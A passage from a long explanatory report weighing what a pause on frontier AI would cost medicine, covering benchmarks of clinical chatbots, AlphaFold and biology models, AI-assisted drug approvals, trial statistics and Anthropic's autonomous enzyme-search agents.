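OpenEvidence did best on these reports, and Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came second. Baichuan-M4 had the best overall score, at 56%, while OpenEvidence scored 44.9%, just above the general-purpose Kimi-K3 at 44.6%. OpenEvidence came seventh when the question stated the problem and gave all the facts. Longer answers scored higher in this test as well. Zhao and colleagues caution that two medical systems are too few to judge the whole class.

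Together, the tests do not support the claim that general-purpose models have made specialised products pointless. The results favour OpenEvidence over its rivals on the sort of question its users ask, though much of the evidence for this comes from a study the company helped to run.

### What "specialised" hides

OpenEvidence may be running on a frontier model, so a win for it does not show that doctors can do without such models. According to TechTarget, the NYU researchers noted that the makers of such products do not disclose their base models, designs or training methods. Other medical products, such as Google's AMIE, openly use general-purpose models, and many hospitals are introducing chatbots that run on these models under contracts that protect patients' data.

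Most clinical products add *retrieval* to a language model. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches a library of guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. The model then writes an answer that cites them. This lets the product use guidelines published after the model was trained, and it lets the doctor check the source. But retrieval can fetch the wrong passage. If the patient is a child and the software retrieves a dosing guideline for adults, the model may give a wrong answer even though it is well referenced.

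No published test isolates what retrieval contributes to OpenEvidence, but Feng's study offers some clues. The general-purpose models in the study could search the web, so it partly compared retrieval from a medical library with open web search. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on the quality of sources, although doctors in the main analysis saw no citations and had to judge sources from the text alone. Among a separate group of doctors who also saw the citations, its lead was 60 points rather than 26 on ease of checking, and 36 rather than 25 on accuracy. The citations might have revealed which system wrote the answer, but they are also a large part of what the product offers. However, the NYU raters scored both retrieval products no higher than Google's free search summaries.

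Companies also build checks around the model. In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that the tool applies GRADE, a standard system for judging the strength of medical evidence. Doximity, a rival, asks specialists to review a sample of its AI's answers.

Feng's team concluded that targeted engineering can make a product much better for its users. Engineers could keep doing that work during a pause on training larger models, by extending the library, improving the search and writing better instructions for the model the product already uses. It is unclear how much a better base model would add. To find out, OpenEvidence would have to run the same software on an older and a newer model and publish the comparison.

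### Medical training and size

The makers of open-weight medical models usually state which model they started from, so researchers can measure what medical training adds. Google's MedGemma, for example, is its small general-purpose model Gemma 3 with further training on medical data. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested both models at two sizes on 1,089 published case reports. The models received the history, test results and images in stages, as a doctor would, and revised their diagnosis each time. Two AI judges scored the diagnoses 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right and 2 for completely right.

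| Model | Parameters | Average score, 0 to 2 | Completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.435 | 2.5% |
| MedGemma | 4 billion | 0.485 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.591 | 5.8% |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 0.606 | 6.6% |
| GPT-5 | not published | 1.140 | 33.9% |

Medical training raised the smaller Gemma model's score by 0.050 and the larger one's by 0.015. Making Gemma nearly seven times larger raised its score by 0.156, about three times the smaller model's gain from medical training. GPT-5, a frontier model in August 2025, scored far higher than all of them.

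Medical training helps small models more, probably because large models have already learned much of the medicine. Developers train general-purpose models on text that includes a great many medical papers, textbooks and web pages, and models with more parameters can retain more of it. Small models retain less, so further training on medical text can still teach them a lot. Ghassemi says in Spichak that general models often overtake smaller custom-built ones once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields.

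Older results suggest that what the base model already knows matters more than its size. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models beat general-purpose Llama 2 models of the same size on clinical reasoning, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of 2023, was weak by later standards, so medical training had more to add. But in *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text, most medical models did worse than general-purpose ones, partly because their base models were by then out of date. A medical model can therefore outperform its own base model and still fall behind newer general-purpose models.

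In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same two effects on complex cases with many kinds of evidence, such as scans, laboratory results and microscope images. Two medical models with 7 billion parameters chose the right final diagnosis in 37% and 39% of the English cases, compared with 34% for the general-purpose model they started from. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65% and senior physicians 72%. The medical models beat the leading general-purpose models in cardiology and respiratory medicine, by 64.1% to 60.0%. However, there may have been as few as 13 cases in those specialties, since three models answering 13 cases would score 64.1% with 25 right answers out of 39. That would be too few to show that small medical models are better in these fields.

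### Models that run inside a hospital

A smaller model can be good enough for some tasks, and if it runs on a hospital's own computers, patients' records never leave the building. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, tested several such models on 207 radiology cases that appeared after the models' training ended. Each case included the patient's history, a written description of the scans and a list of possible diagnoses to choose from.

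Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, got 84.1% right. After further training on diagnostic cases it reached 87.9%, compared with 89.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 91.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 207 cases, the gap between 87.9% and 89.4% is about three answers, which could easily be chance. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gained more from the same kind of training, rising from 80.7% to 86.5%. It can run on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

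This test was easier than the ones on which small models did badly, because a radiologist had already interpreted the scans and put the answer on a short list. When Chen and colleagues replaced images with experts' written findings, every model they tried gained more than ten percentage points. A local model might therefore work well for a hospital that wants help choosing between diagnoses after a radiologist has written the report. Frontier models would do much better at diagnosing a rare disease from raw scans, though even GPT-5 got only a third of the hard cases completely right. A better model could still help with those cases, which is the strongest sign in these tests of a benefit that may depend directly on frontier models.

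The local models also benefited from bigger ones. Munim's team trained Qwen3.5-35B on worked reasoning that a related 122-billion-parameter model had helped to prepare. But Gemma 4, a newer general-purpose model with 31 billion parameters, scored 86.5% with no extra medical training, so a hospital that had waited for the next small model would have got most of the same improvement.

### Pathology

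Medical training gives models a clearer advantage in reading tissue under a microscope. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared PathChat+, a language model adapted to pathology, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. The models answered up to six questions about each case, such as which organ the tissue came from and whether a tumour was malignant. Thirty-one pathologists also answered questions, some in their own specialty and some outside it.

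PathChat+ did not differ significantly from specialists in the relevant field on four of the six tasks, compared with two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. GPT-5 called 33.5% of malignant tumours benign, a mistake that could leave a cancer untreated. PathChat+ made this mistake with 10.8% and Gemini with 8.9%, but Gemini called more benign tumours malignant (19.6%, compared with 16.1% for PathChat+). Gemini was therefore closer to PathChat+ than GPT-5 was, and general-purpose models of the same date can make opposite kinds of mistake.

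PathChat+ never classed a tumour as in situ or of uncertain behaviour, although pathologists need both categories, and it failed to name a tissue in 36 cases. The study found no significant difference between PathChat+ and specialists, but this does not prove they are equal, because only 115 cases had a specialist's answers for comparison. A pathologist had already chosen which parts of each slide to magnify. Three of the researchers belong to the Boston group that developed PathChat. But the study kept its reference answers secret, so models could not have learned them in training, and other researchers can use the study to test newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their successors may have narrowed the gap.

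Pathology is probably an exception to the pattern in medical text because microscope slides are scarcer than written medicine in general-purpose models' training data. Mammograms are also scarce in that data, and general-purpose models lagged behind specialised systems at reading them too.

### Better answers and better health

Nearly all of these tests score answers, but a better answer helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. ARISE also ran a randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-5.4 did better on its safety test than doctors without AI, but they often ignored good advice. Penda's clinicians had done the same in the trial where better notes brought no clear improvement in health.

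The tests may also concentrate on the wrong tasks. Many ask for a diagnosis, but only 13.9% of queries in the Harvard-led study of OpenEvidence's users were about diagnosis. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on that study, 33.1% were about treatment. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, where the doctor is less likely to spot an error. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were right.

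Ghassemi thinks there is too little evidence to say that any of these systems improves patients' health. Rodman replies that nobody expects such evidence from a reference work. His argument is reasonable for a tool that looks up drug doses, but less so for one that its makers promote for high-stakes decisions. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that researchers should compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh, who leads ARISE, thinks this is possible but difficult, because hospitals that choose different tools also differ in many other ways. A randomised trial would avoid that problem, but the models in it might be out of date before it finished.

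## Protein structures and new drugs

Chatbots and screening software help doctors make better use of existing treatments, but the biggest promises about AI in medicine concern treatments that nobody has invented yet. People on both sides of the argument over a pause cite the success of AlphaFold, from the company now called Google DeepMind. Amodei sees it as an early sign of what more capable AI could do, while many who want a pause see it as a sign that narrow systems may be enough.

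AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a long chain of small units called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. The shape determines what can attach to the protein, including which drugs. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape in a laboratory, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, can take years. Predicting the shape from the order alone had been an unsolved problem for half a century.

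### How AlphaFold 2 works

Since 1994 researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories are still working out, so nobody can look up the answers. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 had a total score of 244.0 in the 2020 contest, while the runner-up, from the University of Washington, had 92.1. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

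Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Given a human protein, AlphaFold first searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Suppose the 40th and 112th amino acids touch when the chain folds, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation in either would weaken the bond, so species with a change at position 40 will often have a matching change at position 112. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close together in space.

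The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables, one holding the lined-up sequences and the other with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Over 48 layers, it uses each table to update the other. Its design also reflects the geometric rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A and C cannot be far apart. A smaller part, the structure module, then converts the tables into positions in space, treating each amino acid as a rigid piece that it can move and turn. The program feeds the result back to the start three times to refine it, and gives each amino acid a score for how reliable its position is.

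### The Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, each of which can do about 52 trillion operations a second. The training therefore took at most 128 × 52 trillion × 950,000 seconds, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations (a 6 followed by 21 zeros). Chips seldom run at full speed, and the usual estimate is about 3 × 10²¹, a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. Renting the chips at Google's list price would have cost about $34,000. Developing AlphaFold 2 cost more than that, because this figure leaves out salaries and all the experiments before the final run.

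The data cost far more. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971, held about 170,000 structures by 2020. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, laboratories had spent about $17 billion on them, 500,000 times the rent for the chips. In *Starting at Go*, an essay marking the award of a Lasker prize to AlphaFold's inventors, Rothman (2023) also points out that their achievement depended on decades of experimental work.

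Transformer, a news site that covers AI, explains why this problem suited AI so well. The archive was large and its entries were in a standard format. The program always had to produce the same kind of answer, a shape, and scientists already knew how to check it. Cancer has no such archive. It is more than 200 diseases, and the treatment for any of them might be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell. Measuring what is inside a cell also usually destroys it, so researchers cannot watch the same tumour cell change over time.

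More computing power would not have replaced the archive. Academic researchers later trained an identical network from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy, so a frontier company's resources were not essential either. AlphaFold does depend in some indirect ways on the companies that build frontier models. Google funded it, and it uses *attention*, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to which others. Google researchers built a translation program on attention in 2017, and every leading language model is now based on it.

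Biologists benefited quickly from AI's predictions of protein structure. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, report that laboratories had determined the positions of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins after decades of effort, while AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for 58%. Many of the others belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. But knowing a protein's shape is only a starting point for designing a drug. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used an AlphaFold prediction to find, within 30 days and after making only seven compounds, a molecule that attached to a liver cancer protein. The molecule attached weakly, and the company needed another round of design to strengthen the attachment.

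### Narrow models that are not small

Later biology models were much larger. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs, which makes it more useful to chemists. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a language model trained on billions of proteins. It can generate new ones, including a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest one its makers knew of. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, is a similar model for DNA, trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters.

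| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (operations, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | 93 million | 3 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | a few hundred million | 4 × 10²² |
| ESM3 | 2024 | 98 billion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | 40 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 2023 | not published | 2 × 10²⁵ |

ESM3 and Evo 2 are narrow systems that each handle one kind of data, but both took more computing to train than GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. In an earlier review of more than 360 biology models, its researchers Villalobos and Atanasov found that the models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

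Larger models have not reliably been more useful. As of 2025, protein language models stopped improving with size beyond a few billion parameters on ProteinGym, a standard set of tests for predicting how mutations affect proteins. Smaller models that also used protein structures or aligned sequences did better. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model from 2025 that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, has about 450 million parameters. In the company's own comparisons, it matched or beat the best competing models on 24 of 26 tests.

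The size of these models matters for how governments word a pause. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that a 2023 US executive order made developers report to the government when they used more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both AlphaFolds fall below the biology threshold, while ESM3 and Evo 2 are well above it. A pause that used the biology threshold would stop some narrow models long before it stopped most chatbots. Lawmakers might want this because of the danger of designed viruses, which also led Evo 2's makers to leave viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

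### Antibiotics

Bacteria keep evolving resistance to existing antibiotics, and drug companies have found few new kinds since the 1980s. In 2020 James Collins, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a small neural network to look for a new kind. They tested 2,335 molecules in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network learned to predict this from a molecule's structure, which it treated as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The researchers then ran it on about 6,000 compounds that others had developed as possible drugs, and picked out those that it rated likely to stop *E. coli* from growing and that looked unlike known antibiotics.

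The best candidate was a failed diabetes drug, which the team named halicin. It killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infected mice. The team also ran the network on 107 million other molecules in a few days, tested 23 of them and found that 8 worked. Networks of this type have at most a few million parameters and can run on a single graphics card. Most of the effort went into the laboratory tests that supplied the training data.

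By 2025 the MIT group was generating new molecules as well as searching lists of existing ones. Its programs designed more than 36 million molecules. The researchers made 24, and seven of those killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one cleared drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another cleared skin infections caused by MRSA, a common hospital bacterium. Designing molecules was easier than making them. In the gonorrhoea project, the researchers asked chemical suppliers for 80 of their best designs, and the suppliers could make only two.

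Halicin appears not to have entered a human trial more than six years after its discovery, and the generated antibiotics are also still being tested in animals. A stronger model would probably not have made much difference. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to them, so a company that succeeds in developing one sells very little of it. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Governments could fix this by paying for antibiotics whether or not doctors use them.

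### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within about five years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI for two steps in its search for a treatment. Its software first ranked human proteins by how strongly data from diseased tissue and the scientific literature linked them to the scarring, and the company chose one called TNIK. Other programs then proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them. The company says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing the molecule, rentosertib.

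Insilico has not published the size of the models. The first volunteers took the drug in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so the discovery did not need any of the frontier models released since.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug seems to work. The trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air they could breathe out after a full breath. That amount rose by 98.4 mL on the top dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6 mL). But each group had only about 18 people, and the confidence intervals were wide. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of 119 mL, with a range from slightly below zero to about 240 mL, so the result is promising but chance could still explain it. Some patients stopped taking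 the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

The phase 3 trial, which tests whether the drug works in a larger group, began dosing in September 2026. It will treat about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for a year. The main results should come in late 2029, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. Patients would then have waited about nine years after Insilico chose the molecule, most of that time for trials.

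### Zasocitinib

The drug nearest to American approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly skin patches. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. The FDA is due to decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), and European regulators are reviewing it too.

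Zasocitinib's results are far stronger than rentosertib's. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. More than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to the trade journal AJMC (2026). Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients in a head-to-head trial, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, an existing pill that works in the same way.

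AI deserves only part of the credit for Nimbus's drug. Geneticists had already noticed that people with certain variants of the protein TYK2 get fewer immune diseases, and deucravacitinib, approved in 2022, showed that blocking TYK2 works. To find a molecule that would block it better, Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning together with physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein. The company has not published the size of its machine-learning models. Its head of research told a trade magazine that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use", since his team identified the compound in 2020.

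### The first approvals

Whether an "AI drug" has reached patients depends on how much AI must have contributed for a drug to count as one. By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. But in early September, Westlake University in Hangzhou announced China's conditional approval of Mprosevir, a treatment for mild and moderate COVID-19. People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) calls it the first innovative drug developed with AI in China.

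The Westlake team started from a DNA-encoded library, a mixture of 49 billion compounds, each labeled with a strand of DNA. They mixed in a protein that the virus needs in order to copy itself, washed away whatever did not stick to it, and read the labels of what remained. The method has existed since 1992 but had never led to an approved drug, partly because so many compounds stick to a protein without blocking it. This step left more than 100 candidates. The team used a model they had built for this one protein to choose nine to make and test, and six worked well. AI spared the chemists from making about 90 more compounds, which was useful but a modest part of the work.

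潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the Westlake University team needed only six months to choose its molecule, and three and a half years from the first discovery to the end of the trials. But the team formed in March 2020, and approval came more than six years later. Pfizer began work on a drug against the same viral protein in the same month, and American regulators authorised it in December 2021. Pfizer had advantages that mattered more than a faster search. It could start from a compound it had designed after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and it ran its trials when many people were catching Covid and governments urgently wanted treatments.

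In an interview in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (刘, 2026), Huang Jing, a Westlake professor who works on the models, says that AI has cut costs but has not transformed drug development as a whole, since companies often apply it to only one early step. Huang concludes that a team should collect good data from the start and keep retraining its models on them.

There is older and better evidence that AI has saved lives. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched a database of links between drugs, genes and diseases, many of which software had extracted from scientific papers. The company suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with severe COVID-19. Doctors already knew that the pill was reasonably safe, so it could go almost straight into large trials. In a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who took it died within 28 days, compared with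 14% of those who did not. The FDA approved this use in 2022. Baricitinib does not count as AI-discovered because it was not a new drug.

Narrow tools were enough for all of these drugs. This is limited evidence about future drugs, because a drug near approval in 2026 began development years earlier, when general-purpose models were much weaker. If the models of 2025 or 2026 are choosing better targets, trial results will not show it until about 2030.

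### How much time faster discovery saves

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. Suppose that a typical programme takes 12 years, with 5 for discovery and 7 for human trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total becomes

5 ÷ 10 + 7 = 7.5 years.

Patients get the drug four and a half years sooner, which is a large gain. But making discovery ten times faster cuts the total time by less than half. If discovery took no time, the total would still be seven years.

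AI could do more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About 70% of drugs that enter phase 1, which mainly tests safety, go on to phase 2. About 33% of those go on to phase 3, and 25% to 30% of those get through it. About one drug in 16 therefore passes all three phases (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 6.4%). The table shows how the chance of success changes if AI improves each step in turn. Each row keeps the improvements from the rows above, and the last column assumes that ten drugs for the same disease enter trials and succeed or fail independently.

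| | Years to approval | Successes per 100 drugs entering trials | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 6 | 48% |
| Discovery ten times faster | 7.5 | 6 | 48% |
| Phase 1 success rises to 90% | 7.5 | 8 | 57% |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 66% | 7.5 | 16 | 83% |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 4 | 16 | 83% |

The evidence so far supports the improvement in phase 1, which 21 of the first 24 AI-discovered drugs to complete it passed. In phase 2, 4 of 10 passed, which is close to the usual rate, although with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Bilodeau also warns that the early advantage may not last, citing a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI and that failed in an early trial.

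The two phases test different things. Chemists can make a molecule safer and easier to absorb by improving the molecule itself, and narrow models do this kind of task well. Drugs often fail in phase 2 because blocking the protein chosen as the target does not help the patient. Geneticists calculated in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. Choosing a target means weighing evidence from genetics, tissue samples, animal experiments and thousands of papers, which looks better suited to a general-purpose model than to a narrow one like AlphaFold. If frontier models prove good at this, as advisers or as agents doing the research themselves, patients would lose more from a pause than the record of AI drugs so far suggests.

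However, a pause would not affect drugs already in trials. Better AI would not shorten rentosertib's phase 3 trial unless regulators changed their requirements.

### Whether trials can go faster

Amodei expects clinical trials to speed up. In his 2024 essay he argues that they are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a very large trial to tell such a small effect from chance. He expects AI to produce drugs with much bigger effects, which would pass trials quickly, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Transformer quotes, he calls on regulators to take such drugs seriously and avoid "excessive skepticism".

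The statistics support him on the size of trials. Let *HR* be the death rate among patients who take a drug divided by the rate among those who do not. For a standard trial with two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, it must record about

31.4 ÷ (ln *HR*)² deaths.

A trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (*HR* = 0.8) needs to record about 630 deaths, while 22 are enough for a drug that cuts it by 70% (*HR* = 0.3). If the disease kills half of untreated patients within a year and everyone joins the trial on the same day, a trial of the weaker drug in 1,000 patients would take about 19 months to reach 630 deaths. A trial of the stronger drug in 300 patients would reach 22 in about two months.

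Very effective drugs can get through trials quickly. Imatinib, which turned a deadly leukaemia into a manageable illness, won American approval in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial needed only 170 infections to show that the vaccine worked, because 162 of them were in the placebo group. It also helped that governments had paid for doses in advance, regulators had let the trial phases overlap, and the virus was widespread.

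Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies that improving the odds that a drug works does not make it faster to prove that it does, according to Transformer's summary of her argument. If a trial has to show that more patients are still free of cancer after five years, it takes five years.

Each is right about some diseases. Teslo's objection is weak where patients die quickly, because a trial can quickly show that a very good drug works. It is much stronger for early cancers, where a treatment may prevent deaths that would otherwise have happened eight years later, and for Alzheimer's disease, where the damage starts long before the symptoms. These slow diseases are a large part of what Amodei hopes to cure. Testing for safety also takes a minimum number of patients, however well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect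 that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people.

Teslo wants more and faster early trials in humans, while Amodei wants less demanding trials. Both see value in better *biomarkers*, measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood that show early whether a treatment is working. A reliable biomarker could shorten a five-year wait to a few months. AI might help find such markers, but researchers can confirm that a marker predicts survival only by following patients until some of them die, and those trials will have to run at today's pace.

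## AI agents that do biological research

People decided what to look for in each of those drug projects, and narrow programs then did one or two steps of the work quickly. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using software tools. In principle, an agent built on a general-purpose model could read the literature, pick a question itself, choose an experiment, interpret the result and plan the next one. A narrow system cannot do all this, because the work has no fixed kind of input or output. If biology speeds up mainly through such agents, patients could lose a great deal from a pause in frontier development.

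### The returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something its *marginal return*. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much faster a task would go if whoever was doing it were cleverer. He lists five things that can make the difference very small: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic for anyone to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them.

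He thinks the returns in biology are high, partly because 25 years passed before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes. He also points out that the same few people make so many of the big discoveries, which would be spread among many scientists if they came from random searching. Successful projects were often small or began as an afterthought, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams, or many copies of a model, could work on them at once.

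Amodei describes a "virtual biologist", an AI that analyses data and also designs and runs experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data, and he replies that they are picturing the wrong kind of AI.

A simple formula shows how much such an agent would have to do:

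length of a project = rounds of experiments × (waiting time + thinking time)

Suppose a project needs 30 consecutive rounds, each with 10 days of waiting for cells to grow and 10 days of analysis and planning. It takes 30 × 20 = 600 days. An agent that does the analysis and planning instantly only halves this, to 300 days. If it also chooses better experiments and needs only 10 rounds, the project takes 100 days. To reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up, it would also have to shorten the waiting, perhaps by inventing a faster method. Faster thinking is the easiest of these improvements to achieve and brings the smallest gain.

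The history of CRISPR only partly supports Amodei's argument. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, and in 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out that many of the sequences between them came from viruses. He had compared about 4,500 of these sequences with the public databases, and only 88 resembled anything known, because laboratories had sequenced so few viruses. Ten years earlier, even a more intelligent researcher would have had almost nothing to compare them with. Several journals then rejected Mojica's paper, which appeared in 2005. Missing data and poor judgement by editors therefore explain much of the delay. The next seven years, before researchers turned CRISPR into a programmable tool, fit Amodei's account better, although they included a lot of necessary laboratory work.

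### The enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. Its paper *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that many of biology's most useful tools began with a scientist noticing something odd in nature. For example, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of PCR, the DNA-copying method behind many medical tests. Anthropic wanted to know whether general-purpose models could make such discoveries systematically.

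Its researchers chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that bacteria often use to fight viruses. They asked Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's frontier models at the time, to find new systems containing these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. One agent planned and ran each task and a second reviewed it. Agents could open new tasks as they went, and nobody intervened during the run. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them. The agents then filed 19 reports for people to read.

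An agent made the announced discovery on a detour, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the copies, checked whether any known system looked similar, and looked for earlier papers before writing up the find. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR has a similar row, which stores the guides that lead it to its targets.

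Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the row produces a set of separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something, though nobody knows what. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and there is no evidence that ART edits genes. ART is of interest because the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

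Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, the Anthropic team, argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search needed a language model. Ordinary software sorts DNA by features somebody chose beforehand, so it misses anything unexpected. An expert would notice an oddity but cannot read a whole database. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3,564 families would take an expert 594 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

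That is a real advantage, but it comes more from patient, inexpensive searching than from great intelligence. Programs that find repeats in DNA have existed since the 1990s, and one of them could probably have picked out this row if somebody had thought to look there. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who says such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Amodei's argument was about a shortage of brilliant people. A less capable model might be enough to make up for a shortage of patient ones, which could be tested by giving an older or smaller model the same brief.

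### The objection from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the same pattern. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and the new finding matched its work.

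Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his research, and he says he cannot show that it did. According to Recul, he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Because Mestre's work is unpublished, outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's. His point about human direction has some merit, since four of the six people who wrote the Anthropic paper are senior molecular biologists, and the team chose which enzymes to search for.

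If Mestre is right that the findings match, the agents reached a result he had already reached as a doctoral student, and a pause would have delayed the discovery only until he published. However, he used Claude extensively during his doctorate, so his work is not a clear example of research done without general-purpose models.

### Google's co-scientist and Robin

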